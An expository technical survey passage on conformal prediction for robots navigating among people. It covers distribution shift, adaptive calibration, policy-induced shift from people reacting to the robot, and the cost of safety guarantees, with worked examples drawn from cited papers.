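A tighter version of the bound depends only on the distribution of the prediction errors. People in another city may dress differently, but that doesn't reduce coverage if the predictor ignores clothes and its errors stay the same. The bound also applies to dependent data, as long as swapping the new error with one from the calibration data would be hard to notice. For the pedestrian in a hurry, the swap would be easy to notice because it would put one small error in a run of large ones, so the bound guarantees little.

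The numbers in the table depend on the assumed drift of 0.001 a day. Designers can pick sensible weights with only a rough idea that people change gradually, but they can't calculate how much they lose without knowing how fast people change. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningless when the bound is very large.

### Enlarging the set

A robust method protects against every new distribution within a chosen distance $r$ of the old one. The argument is short when the distance is total variation. If the errors in the new place follow a distribution within $r$ of the old one, then for any radius $C$,

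$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{error}\le C)\ \ge\ P_{\text{old}}(\text{error}\le C)-r,$$

so designers who calibrate at $1-\alpha+r$ still get coverage of $1-\alpha$. For a 90% target and $r=0.05$, they calibrate at 95%. Once $r$ reaches 0.1, they would have to calibrate at 100%, and the region becomes infinite.

Other distances measure how far the errors move. If no error in the new place is more than 0.2 metres larger than its counterpart in the old one, adding 0.2 metres to the radius is enough. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) expresses both kinds of correction as the ordinary threshold plus a margin that depends on $r$.

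This protection requires large regions because the method accounts for the size of the shift but not its direction. On the school route, coverage fell by 15 points, so the two error distributions are at least 0.15 apart in total variation. With a 5% error allowance, the method would need an infinite region, whereas reweighting only needed a larger radius. The old calibration data also contain no information about $r$, so someone has to choose it or estimate it from data collected in the new place.

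### Adjusting after every step

Machines that soon find out whether they were right can correct themselves without knowing anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, build the set at step $t$ with an adjustable error rate $\alpha_t$ in place of the target $\alpha$. Afterwards they record $\mathrm{err}_t=1$ if the set missed and 0 if it didn't, and update:

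$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from two facts. The first is that $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the set includes everything, so the next step can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next step must be a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. Since no update changes $\alpha_t$ by more than $\gamma$, it can't go more than $\gamma$ below 0 or above 1.

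The other fact is that the updates add up. After $T$ steps,

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The numerator can't exceed $\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma$ in size, so

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

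This bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chose. With a target of 0.1, $\alpha_1=0.1$, $\gamma=0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the right-hand side is $0.91/10=0.091$. The bound therefore guarantees only that the miss rate is within about 9 percentage points of the target.

The full 9-point gap can occur only in the harmless direction, where there are too few misses and the sets are needlessly large. The miss rate exceeds the target only if $\alpha_{T+1}$ is below $\alpha_1$, and $\alpha_{T+1}$ can't fall below $-\gamma$. The excess is therefore at most $0.11/10$, or 1.1 points, and the miss rate is at most 11.1%. This limit is looser over short periods. After 100 steps, or ten seconds for a robot that predicts ten times a second, the miss rate could be as high as 21%.

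A larger $\gamma$ tightens the bound but makes the sets vary more in size. With $\gamma=1$, the miss rate after 1,000 steps is within 0.2 percentage points of the target, but a single miss at the start lowers $\alpha_t$ to −0.8, and the set then includes every possible outcome for at least eight steps. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma=0.005$ to predict how much share prices would fluctuate. Their method's coverage stayed near 90% in every two-year window, whereas the coverage of a version with a fixed error rate did not for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

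### What a long-run average allows

Online methods guarantee coverage only on average over time because, as *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) explains, no method can guarantee it at each moment without assumptions about the data. If the next person might do anything, past errors give no information about what that person will do.

Average coverage is a weak form of safety. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that ignores the data. For a 90% target, it outputs an infinite set, which contains every possible outcome, at nine of every ten steps and an empty set at the tenth, so its coverage is exactly 90% at the end of every ten steps. A robot that relied on it would find no safe move at nine steps and assume at the tenth that nobody was there.

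Adaptive conformal inference is much better than that in practice, but its guarantee doesn't rule out similar behaviour. Starting from $\alpha_t=0.1$ with $\gamma=0.01$, the robot can miss 12 times in a row before its prediction set has to include everything. At ten predictions a second, that is 1.2 seconds, which is long enough to hit someone. The robot will then be very cautious for a while, and its average coverage will recover even if it has already hit someone.

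Designers also can't turn the average miss rate into a guarantee for a whole trip. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) pairs a route planner that uses ordinary calibrated margins with a local planner that adapts its margins online. The paper's safety theorem adds up the miss rates along a path, so it requires a bound on the miss rate at every moment, but the adaptive part provides only an average.

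### Adaptive sets among pedestrians

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning Among Dynamic Agents*, put adaptive sets inside a model predictive controller. The sets adjust as the predictor's accuracy or the agents' motion changes. If the planner always finds a feasible path, the method bounds how often the robot is unsafe, averaged over time. The team tested it on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee, which gives little evidence about how it would work around people because a frisbee's flight depends on physics.

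For pedestrians, the best evidence comes from a competing method. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, argue that covering every possible movement is excessive, because most prediction errors don't affect what the robot should do. They leave out prediction sets and adjust the decision itself. A dial $\lambda$ runs from cautious to aggressive, and after each step the robot observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates:

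$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\varepsilon-\ell_t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average loss the designers accept and $\eta$ is the step size. Adaptive conformal inference is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the dial is the error rate.

The proof needs one assumption about the world. There must be a setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ such that, if the dial stays at or below it for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than $\varepsilon$. The $K$ steps allow for a robot that can't swerve instantly. The average loss after $t\ge K$ steps is then at most

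$$\varepsilon+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{t}.$$

A prediction set always has a safe setting because it can include everything, but a decision may not have one. For example, a robot in the middle of a dense crowd may have no safe option, not even standing still.

The team tested the controller on one busy scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead videos of a university campus. The robot had to cross a junction among the recorded pedestrians, and an adjustable parameter controlled how strongly its planner avoided them. One comparison method, following Dixit and colleagues, built adaptive prediction sets with a 99% coverage target and steered the robot around them.

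| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | yes |
| Adaptive prediction sets, three step sizes | 24.7–27.2 s | 0.08–0.80 m | 4.6–5.2 m | yes, each time |
| Adjusted decisions, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | yes |
| Adjusted decisions, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m | no |
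| Always cautious | never arrives | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | no |

Lekeufack and colleagues give two reasons why the planner with adaptive sets can collide. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that no path was left, and the robot stood still while pedestrians walked into it. In one case, an error about a distant pedestrian who was not in its path blocked the robot. The recorded pedestrians couldn't see the robot, and people who could see it might have walked around it.

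The adjusted decisions did better, but the theorem doesn't explain why they avoided collisions. The loss was based on the distance to the nearest person, and the controller aimed to keep the *average* distance at 2 metres or more. The planner that ignored people hit someone even though its average distance was 4.1 metres, well above that target. The step size helped, because it was large enough for the robot to react as people came near, but designers have to find such a step size by trial. The evidence is also limited to one scene with one start and goal.

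Limiting average losses makes sense when later successes can make up for earlier failures. In another of the team's simulations, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt and the dial sets the belt's speed. Across 1,000 runs, the controller kept the average share of failed grasps within its 5% limit while still picking many items. A factory can accept an occasional dropped item in exchange for a faster belt.

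### Teachers who change their minds

Online correction needs to know whether each prediction was right. A robot sees where a pedestrian went, but it learns what its teacher would have done only when the teacher steps in. Zhao and colleagues adapt the update to this setting. Their robot predicts the teacher's next action and puts an interval of width $q_t$ around it. If $p_t$ is the probability that the teacher gives feedback at step $t$, then after feedback

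$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma_t}{p_t}(\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha),$$

and otherwise $q_t$ stays the same. If feedback arrives a tenth of the time, each correction counts ten times as much, so the average correction is the same as with constant feedback. They prove that coverage reaches the target in the long run, but point out that real robots run for a limited time.

In ConformalDAgger, the robot hands control to its teacher when one of these intervals gets wider than a set threshold. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is an older method in which a robot adds its teacher's corrections to its training data and retrains.

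In simulation, the robot had to put a cup where the teacher wanted it. The simulated teacher intervened unprompted at 20% of the steps, and changed the goal in the fifth round. ConformalDAgger raised the teacher's share of the steps to about 60% that round. EnsembleDAgger, which requests help mainly when several copies of its policy disagree, stayed near 30%. The copies had learned from the same earlier demonstrations, so they could agree and all be wrong. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot was closer to the teacher's new goal.

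The intervals lost coverage at the change. ConformalDAgger's miss rate reached 40% and later settled at about 20%, twice the 10% target that the team used in its other tests. EnsembleDAgger's miss rate reached 100% and settled at about 40%. When the goal moved in three smaller stages, ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than EnsembleDAgger only in the middle stage. It had no clear advantage when the teacher stayed the same or when only the robot's starting position changed.

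On the real arm, the teacher demonstrated the straight stroke 50 times and then switched to the zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for much more help after the switch, and after retraining it made a more distinct zigzag than robots trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger, which asked for less help. With LazyDAgger, another older method, the robot asked about as often overall but not reliably in every run, so it collected less data on the new stroke.

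In these tests, the teacher's current behavior always counts as correct. The robot can't tell whether the teacher's preferences have changed or the teacher is tired and making sloppy strokes, and it would learn the new behavior in either case.

The robot also benefited from a teacher who sometimes stepped in unasked. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a harder setting, in which the learner sees the right answer only when it asks instead of predicting, so it never finds out whether a set it relied on was correct. A household robot is in a similar position if its owner doesn't point out its mistakes.

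### Generating calibration data for a new environment

Rahaman and colleagues object that adaptive methods guarantee safety only on average over time. They want a guarantee for each mission, so they return to calibrating in advance and try to get calibration data that fit the new environment.

They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, captures how environments differ. They train a diffusion model, a type of network often used to generate images, on data from several environments. During deployment, the robot measures the quantity, and the model generates prediction errors typical of an environment with that value, which serve as the calibration data. Since the model is imperfect, a robust margin covers the remaining distance $r$ between generated and real errors. This distance should be much smaller than the distance between the old and new environments,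 so the regions can stay reasonably small.

If $r$ is large enough and the planner always finds a feasible path, the robot keeps its distance throughout a mission with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The team tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They created ten environments by changing the agents' speeds and destinations, trained the diffusion model on five, and held out the other five. The observable quantity was the agents' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

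With a 90% coverage target, a planner that used fixed calibration data from one environment was often unsafe when it planned only once, at the start. Synthetic data without the margin also led to violations. With the margin, the planner met the target and was almost always safe in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage had fallen, so the planner's reactions to new observations may account for much of the safety in such tests.

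The unseen environments were fairly easy cases because they lay between or next to the ones used for training. Rahaman and colleagues say that $r$ can't be known without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few recordings made in the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar environments they have data for. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. Planning could also be too slow. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, it took under half a second on average, but the simulated robot moves in steps of an eighth of a second.

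The method also assumes that the measured quantity captures everything that matters about the shift. Sideways speed was a good choice in a simulation where the team changed speeds and destinations, but a robot in a new city would have to measure whatever makes people there behave differently. The robot itself might change how people behave, and Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts of that kind to future work.

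## What if people react to the machine?

When a robot plans around the region where it predicts a person will be, a change in that region changes the robot's path, and people nearby respond to the path. Suppose a team records pedestrians around a robot that passes close to them, and calibrates the region's radius to 0.6 metres. Using that radius, the robot swings wide. Some pedestrians who used to step aside now walk straight on, and others cross in front. The team measured 0.6 metres when the robot passed closer to people, so they record again and get 0.9 metres. The robot then swings even wider, and nobody knows whether 0.9 metres is right for how people respond to the new path.

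When people react to a change in the machine's behaviour, the machine has caused a distribution shift, called policy-induced shift. Most repairs for other shifts don't help. Reweighting, for example, fails because people who look the same to the machine now behave differently. Adaptive conformal inference still works, but it limits only the average miss rate over time.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

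Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a prediction can either fulfil itself or make itself wrong.

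Instead of one population, there is now a population $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for every model $\theta$ that the designers might deploy. The usual response is to retrain on whatever data the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error on a case $Z$. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, which makes it a fixed point of this loop.

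Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a pedestrian at a kerb. Suppose a car forecasts that the pedestrian will cross with probability $f$. The higher the forecast, the more the car slows down, which encourages the pedestrian to cross, so the actual probability of crossing is $0.7+0.25(f-0.5)$. A forecast of 70% leads to crossing 75% of the time. Retraining on that result raises the forecast to 75%, which leads to crossing 76.25% of the time. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at 76.7%, where it matches the frequency of crossing.

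The stable forecast is calibrated to the behaviour that follows from acting on it, but a forecast of 90% has the lowest squared error. That forecast leads people to cross 80% of the time, so it is ten points too high. It also makes people more predictable, which reduces the squared error by more than the exaggeration adds. Designers who tune a predictor for accuracy in deployment could therefore end up with an uncalibrated one that steers people's behaviour.

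In the example, each round of retraining cuts the distance to the stable point to a quarter of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in general if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge.

A conformal radius can be stable in the same sense. A radius of 0.9 metres is stable if recalculating it from recordings of people around a robot that uses that radius gives 0.9 metres again. The difficulty is finding a stable radius without endangering people during the search.

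### A margin for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a radius that is too large and shrink it in rounds:

1. Choose a radius $r$ so large that the robot is safe however people respond, and run the resulting policy many times.
2. Calibrate on those recordings, using the worst-step score for each path. The resulting threshold $q$ is valid for the policy that produced the recordings.
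3. Bound how far people's paths could move if the policy changed.
4. Choose a new radius $r'$ that covers $q$ plus that movement.
5. Plan again with $r'$ and repeat.

The bound in step 3 is the product of two numbers. If the policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a constant $\beta$ limits how far a person's path moves:

$$\max_t\|y_t(\pi')-y_t(\pi)\|\ \le\ \beta\,\|\pi'-\pi\|.$$

Another constant, $L_U$, limits how much the planner changes the policy when the radius changes by one metre. Their product $\kappa=\beta L_U$ is the furthest a person's path can move, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. Since the score is a distance, it can't grow by more than the path moves. The new radius is therefore large enough if

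$$r'\ \ge\ q+\kappa\,|r'-r|.$$

The unknown $r'$ is on both sides because the robot's next policy depends on the radius that has to make it safe. When $q$ is below $r$, the smallest solution is

$$r'=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose $\kappa=0.2$, the robot has been using a radius of 2.0 metres, and the recordings give $q=1.0$. The new radius is $(1.0+0.4)/1.2\approx 1.17$ metres. This leaves 0.17 metres for the reaction, 0.2 times the 0.83 metres the radius shrank. If the next recordings give 0.9 metres, the radius falls to 0.94 metres.

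Once the radius stops changing, the margin disappears and $r=q$, so a team that recalibrated without a margin would be looking for the same radius. The margin protects people during the rounds before the radius settles.

If people turn out to be less predictable than the current radius allows, $q$ is above $r$ and the radius has to grow to $(q-\kappa r)/(1-\kappa)$. This works only if $\kappa$ is below 1. Otherwise, each centimetre added to the radius could move people by at least a centimetre, so no increase is guaranteed to be enough.

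The convergence theorem is stricter. It says that each round multiplies the distance to the stable radius by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, plus sampling error, and this factor is below 1 only if $\kappa$ is below 1/3. With $\kappa=0.2$ the bound halves each round, and with $\kappa=0.6$ it triples. But that factor comes from rounds in which the radius grows. When the radius shrinks, the same proof gives $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.75 for $\kappa=0.6$. A process whose radius starts far too large and mostly shrinks can therefore settle even where the theorem doesn't apply.

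Safety in each round depends only on a correct bound and a feasible plan, not on convergence. But in any round, an unlucky calibration set can make the radius too small. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow a 5% chance of this per round, so the guaranteed probability that every radius is large enough falls to about 36% over 20 rounds.

### Lost coverage without collisions

In their first simulation, a car and a pedestrian share an open area for five seconds. The pedestrian walks at half a metre per second, and a formula pushes them away from the car, more strongly as it gets closer. The team deliberately left this push out of the predictor. They ran each policy 1,000 times per round and aimed for 90% coverage.

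With the margin, coverage of the pedestrian's path stayed at the target while the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 metres. Two methods that calibrated only once ended up with a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage fell to near zero. Recalibrating every round without the margin also reduced coverage to near zero in the early rounds, and coverage recovered only when the radius had settled.

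Coverage fell this far because the simulated pedestrians are nearly identical, with random variation adding only about 0.11 metres in each direction by the end of the walk. When the car's new path causes one of them to leave the tube, nearly all of them leave it. Real pedestrians vary more, so coverage would presumably fall more gradually if the radius were somewhat too small.

Coverage can also be near zero without the car hitting anyone. The formula always pushes the pedestrian away from the car, so most forecast errors leave more room between them. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026), on robots in crowds, makes the same point about people who yield, since they free up space when they depart from the forecast. A planner that treats every error as dangerous widens its margin in these cases, when it could go ahead.

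In the second simulation, one quadcopter flies among five others with $\kappa=0.6$, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply. The radius started at 8 metres. The first recordings gave about 1.31 metres, so the next radius was $(1.31+0.6\times 8)/1.6\approx 3.82$ metres, and by the fifth round it was about 1.02. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. The team used the largest of the five neighbours' thresholds, which in theory gives 90% coverage for each neighbour separately, not for all five at once.

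None of the rules led to a collision in this test, including those that calibrated only once. Losing coverage removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause harm. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute the lack of collisions to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid them in training and hardly changed their behaviour when the policy changed. The test therefore gives no evidence that the margin prevents collisions.

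### Recalibrating until the radius settles

Binny and Dixit calibrate repeatedly instead of adding a margin for the reaction. They start with a planner that ignores prediction errors, calibrate the radii on its encounters, give the planner the new radii, and repeat until the radii barely change. To avoid large jumps, they mix each new radius with the old one, although the new one gets 80–90% of the weight. They prove that the loop converges if the response to a change in the radii is weak enough.

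They tested this on simulated vehicles that cross a circular area and avoid one another. Only one vehicle used calibrated regions in the two-vehicle test, while all of them did in the three-vehicle test. Success meant reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Test | Method | Predictions missed | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 15% misses allowed | No regions | – | 43% | 57% |
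| | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated in rounds | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three vehicles, 10% misses allowed | No regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Recalibrated in rounds | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating only once left the regions too large with two vehicles and too small with three. With two vehicles, the calibration data came from encounters full of near misses and late swerves. When one vehicle began to keep its distance, the other strayed less from its route (0.08 metres on average instead of 0.12) and presumably became easier to predict. The regions were then much larger than necessary, and some encounters ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all of them began to make detours at once. The other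 vehicles' average deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.72 metres, and the old regions were wrong for two predictions in five.

A designer who expects people to react therefore can't simply add caution, because it isn't obvious whether the old region is too small or too large. Collision rates again changed much less than coverage. With three vehicles, the miss rate was 40.4%, but collisions occurred in 2.3% of runs, far fewer than without any regions.

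Recalibration largely repaired both cases. The version with a fixed predictor still missed 11.0% with three vehicles, slightly more than the 10% allowed, although 200 test runs are too few to rule out chance. More worryingly, its radii began to change again when the team continued the loop past its stopping point. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point is unstable. The second round had done better than the fourth, with 9.8% missed. A stopping rule that looks for small changes can end the loop when the radii have only paused briefly.

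The guarantee also applies only at the fixed point. In the two-vehicle test, the round that supplied the first calibration data had a collision rate of 42.5%. That's acceptable in a simulator, but no one could collect data this way among pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the problem by approaching the stable radius from the safe side, but they need to know $\kappa$ to do so.

### Simulating the reaction before each move

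In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) run the loop in simulation while the robot operates. The robot first plans as if its predictions were perfect. A simulator then generates several ways the crowd might respond to that plan, and the predictor's errors in those simulations determine the radii. The robot plans again with these radii, and the simulator generates responses to the new plan. After one to ten rounds, the robot carries out the latest plan.

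The radii are therefore specific to a particular plan and moment. In one run that Huang and colleagues show, they are larger while the robot is in the middle of the crowd than before or after. A radius that designers compute only once would stay the same throughout.

In 100 test runs with ten simulated people, the new method's regions contained a person's path over the next 1.25 seconds 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the old method, which used radii calibrated in advance on crowds without a robot. But the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs with the new method and 99% with the old one. When it replanned every quarter of a second, coverage was 90% with the new method and 82% with the old one, and the success rates were 97% and 100%. Differences of one to three runs in a hundred could easily be chance, so the better coverage had no visible effect on collisions.

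The theorem gives little reassurance here. If the loop converges and a feasible plan exists, the robot stays clear of all $N$ people over $T$ steps with probability at least

$$1-\alpha N T.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, ten people and five steps, the bound is $1-2.5=-1.5$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound is negative even for the smallest crowd in the tests, which has five people. For a 95% guarantee with ten people, the team would have to calibrate each radius at 99.9%.

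The quality of the simulator matters more. Huang and colleagues used the ORCA simulator both to calibrate the radii and to generate the test crowds. One round worked about as well as ten, which they attribute to using the same simulator for both. They expect real people to require more rounds. But more rounds can only make the radii consistent with the simulator. If real pedestrians hesitate where simulated ones step aside, the radii will converge to the wrong values.

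### What the guarantee assumes about people

| Method | Assumption about people's reactions | When the guarantee starts | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | A known number limits how far paths move | First round, if the starting radius is safe | Simulated pedestrian and quadcopters |
| Binny and Dixit | Weak enough for the loop to converge | At the fixed point | Simulated vehicles |
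| Huang and colleagues | The simulator reproduces them | When plan and reactions stop changing | Simulated crowds |

No real person reacted to a robot in any of these tests.

All three assumptions go beyond exchangeability, and data from the old policy can't confirm them. Suppose pedestrians in two towns behave identically around a robot running the old policy. When a new policy makes the robot leave wider gaps, people in one town walk on as before, while people in the other run through the gaps. The team can't tell the towns apart from recordings made under the old policy, however many it has. A method that guarantees coverage for the new policy has to exclude the second town by assumption or make the region large enough for both.

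A limit on how strongly people react is a much weaker assumption than a full model of the person, since it doesn't specify what they will do. But it is still an assumption about human behaviour, so the guarantee is no longer distribution-free, and the guarantee fails if the limit is set too low.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) defines a sensitivity $L$ such that if two predictors differ by $d$, the populations they produce differ by at most $L\,d$ in total variation. When $L$ can be 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and prediction sets that ever rule anything out, however much data it uses.

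The proof compares two populations that react almost identically. In the kerb example, people in one town cross slightly more often than the car forecasts, and people in the other cross slightly less often. Each round of retraining moves the forecast a little further, until nearly everyone crosses in the first town and almost no one does in the second. The initial difference can be too small to detect from $n$ recordings. At the end, the only useful set with good coverage is "crosses" in the first town and "waits" in the second, so a method that has to work in both towns must always keep both options.

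When $L$ is below 1, a small difference $\delta$ in how people react becomes a difference of $\delta/(1-L)$ at the stable point. With $L=0.9$, one percentage point becomes ten. The data needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 for $L=0.5$ and 100 for $L=0.9$. These are worst cases over all populations with that sensitivity. A real town with strong reactions may be easier, but designers can't know that without learning something about how its people react.

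### Where the bound comes from

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for $\beta$ that multiplies the possible reactions step by step, and they warn that the result grows exponentially with the length of the plan. In their car simulation, if the pedestrian stays at least 0.8 metres from the car, the formula allows a 1 metre per second change in the car's velocity to move the pedestrian by about 190 metres, but the push in that simulation can't move the pedestrian more than 5 metres in the five seconds available.

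Their practical alternative is to try a range of radii, measure how much people's paths change between them, and use the steepest change as the estimate. Under further assumptions, this gives a valid bound with high probability. But to measure how people react to small radii, the team has to run those policies before it has the bound it needs to judge whether they are safe. Simulation avoids the danger, but the team must then ask again whether simulated people react like real ones.

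The same difficulty appears outside robotics. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, consider a bank that relaxes its lending rule in stages while keeping its expected loss below a limit $\alpha$. The bank starts with a rule so strict that it can't lose anything, and takes a step only if

$$\text{measured loss}+\text{sampling allowance}+\tau\times\text{size of the step}\ \le\ \alpha.$$

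If the limit is 10%, the measured loss is 6% and the sampling allowance is 1%, a step of 0.05 with $\tau=0.5$ adds 2.5 points. The total is 9.5%, so the step is allowed. The guarantee requires $\tau$ to exceed the true strength of the reaction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this strength is usually unknown, and suggest choosing $\tau$ from knowledge of the field.

A limit on how far each path moves also fits some human reactions badly. A pedestrian at a kerb might cross if the car slows to 20 kilometres an hour but wait if it slows only to 21. A tiny change in the car's plan then moves that person by several metres, so $\beta$ would have to be enormous. The share of pedestrians who are that close to changing their minds may still be small, so a limit on the share of people who behave differently, as in Mahrous and Di Pietro's definition, can be reasonable even when a limit in metres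 isn't.

Designers do not need either limit if they test a policy before relying on it. The threshold $q$ from step 2 is valid for the policy that produced the recordings, however people reacted to it. If $q$ is no larger than the radius this policy already uses, designers can keep the policy and have a guarantee that needs no bound. The bound is necessary only for a guarantee about an untried policy. Instead of relying on the bound, designers can test each smaller radius in a supervised trial and apply a statistical correction for the number of radii tried. No guarantee covers the trials themselves, and people may behave differently around a car with a safety driver in it.

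### People who learn

Even a tested policy stays safe only while people keep reacting to it in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same population. This is plausible for reactions that take seconds, such as stepping aside, but less so for habits that form over months.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) describes crossing the street as a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers because a driver might not stop. If self-driving cars reliably stop, pedestrians can step out in front of them with little risk, and the cars make slow progress on busy streets. This incentive is real, but the paper argues from game theory and does not measure what pedestrians do.

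Mahrous and Di Pietro's analysis of strategic behaviour supports this. In their example, people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a machine, and the sensitivity $L$ is larger when the change is easier for them. If a car always stops, people can step out in front of it with less risk. More cautious planning could therefore increase $L$, which must be small for the guarantee to hold.

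Suppose a team runs a trial for a few weeks and finds that its car needs a radius of 0.5 metres, plus 0.3 metres for every metre of radius it already uses. The stable radius is $0.5/(1-0.3)\approx 0.71$ metres. After a year, people have learned that the car gives way, and the 0.3 has risen to 0.9. The stable radius is now $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$ metres, and a car that needs that much room may hardly move. The team measured people's reactions correctly, but only for people who didn't yet know the car.

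Familiarity could also help, because people who know where a delivery robot usually goes may give it space earlier and move less unexpectedly. *Learning When to Adapt* treats reactions as varying between individuals, places and times, and uses each pedestrian's recent movements to estimate how likely they are to respond to the robot. The robot then adjusts a cautious policy based on that estimate. The estimate can keep up with changing habits better than one fixed number, but it is still a model of the person and can be wrong.

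Principals can adapt as well. If a household robot asks whenever a request is unclear, its owner has less reason to be precise, since they can say "the bowl", answer a question, and get the right bowl. The share of ambiguous requests then rises above the share in the calibration data, and the robot asks more often. If the robot rarely asks and sometimes gets things wrong, its owner may learn to spell out every request, and the calibrated sets become larger than necessary. Designers can't tell which of these will happen from requests they collect before anyone has lived with the robot.

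## How much usefulness does the guarantee cost?

A robot that avoids everywhere a person might go is safe, but it may never reach its destination. The larger the region it avoids, the less often a person will move outside that region, but the fewer paths the robot has left, until eventually it has none.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied the freezing robot problem, in which a planner judges every forward path in a crowd to be unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, even though a workable path usually exists.

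Poor prediction is one cause. If a robot assumes that people keep their current velocity apart from random changes, its uncertainty about their positions grows with every step it predicts. A few seconds ahead, the regions that a handful of pedestrians might occupy merge and block the robot's path. Better predictors and frequent replanning shrink these regions.

The other cause is that the planner ignores cooperation. Suppose three people walk side by side, 0.9 metres apart, down a corridor 3 metres wide. A robot coming towards them must keep its centre at least half a metre from each of theirs. It can't get through, even if it predicts their paths perfectly. But if the person in the middle moves 10 centimetres to one side, as most people would, there is just enough room.

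Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, generalizes the argument. Even if a planner knows everyone's future path perfectly, when it treats those paths as fixed, each extra person takes up space, so the best remaining path gets worse as the crowd grows. Uncertainty can only block more space. Better prediction therefore can't solve the problem in a dense crowd.

Trautman's thesis shows that in sparse crowds, keeping the uncertainty of predictions small can be enough to prevent freezing. Trautman and Krause's conclusion that prediction and its uncertainty have "little to do with" freezing is therefore too strong for such crowds.

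Trautman's remedy predicts the robot and the people jointly. It starts with a separate prediction for each and multiplies in a factor for every pair at every moment:

$$1-a\,e^{-d^2/(2h^2)}.$$

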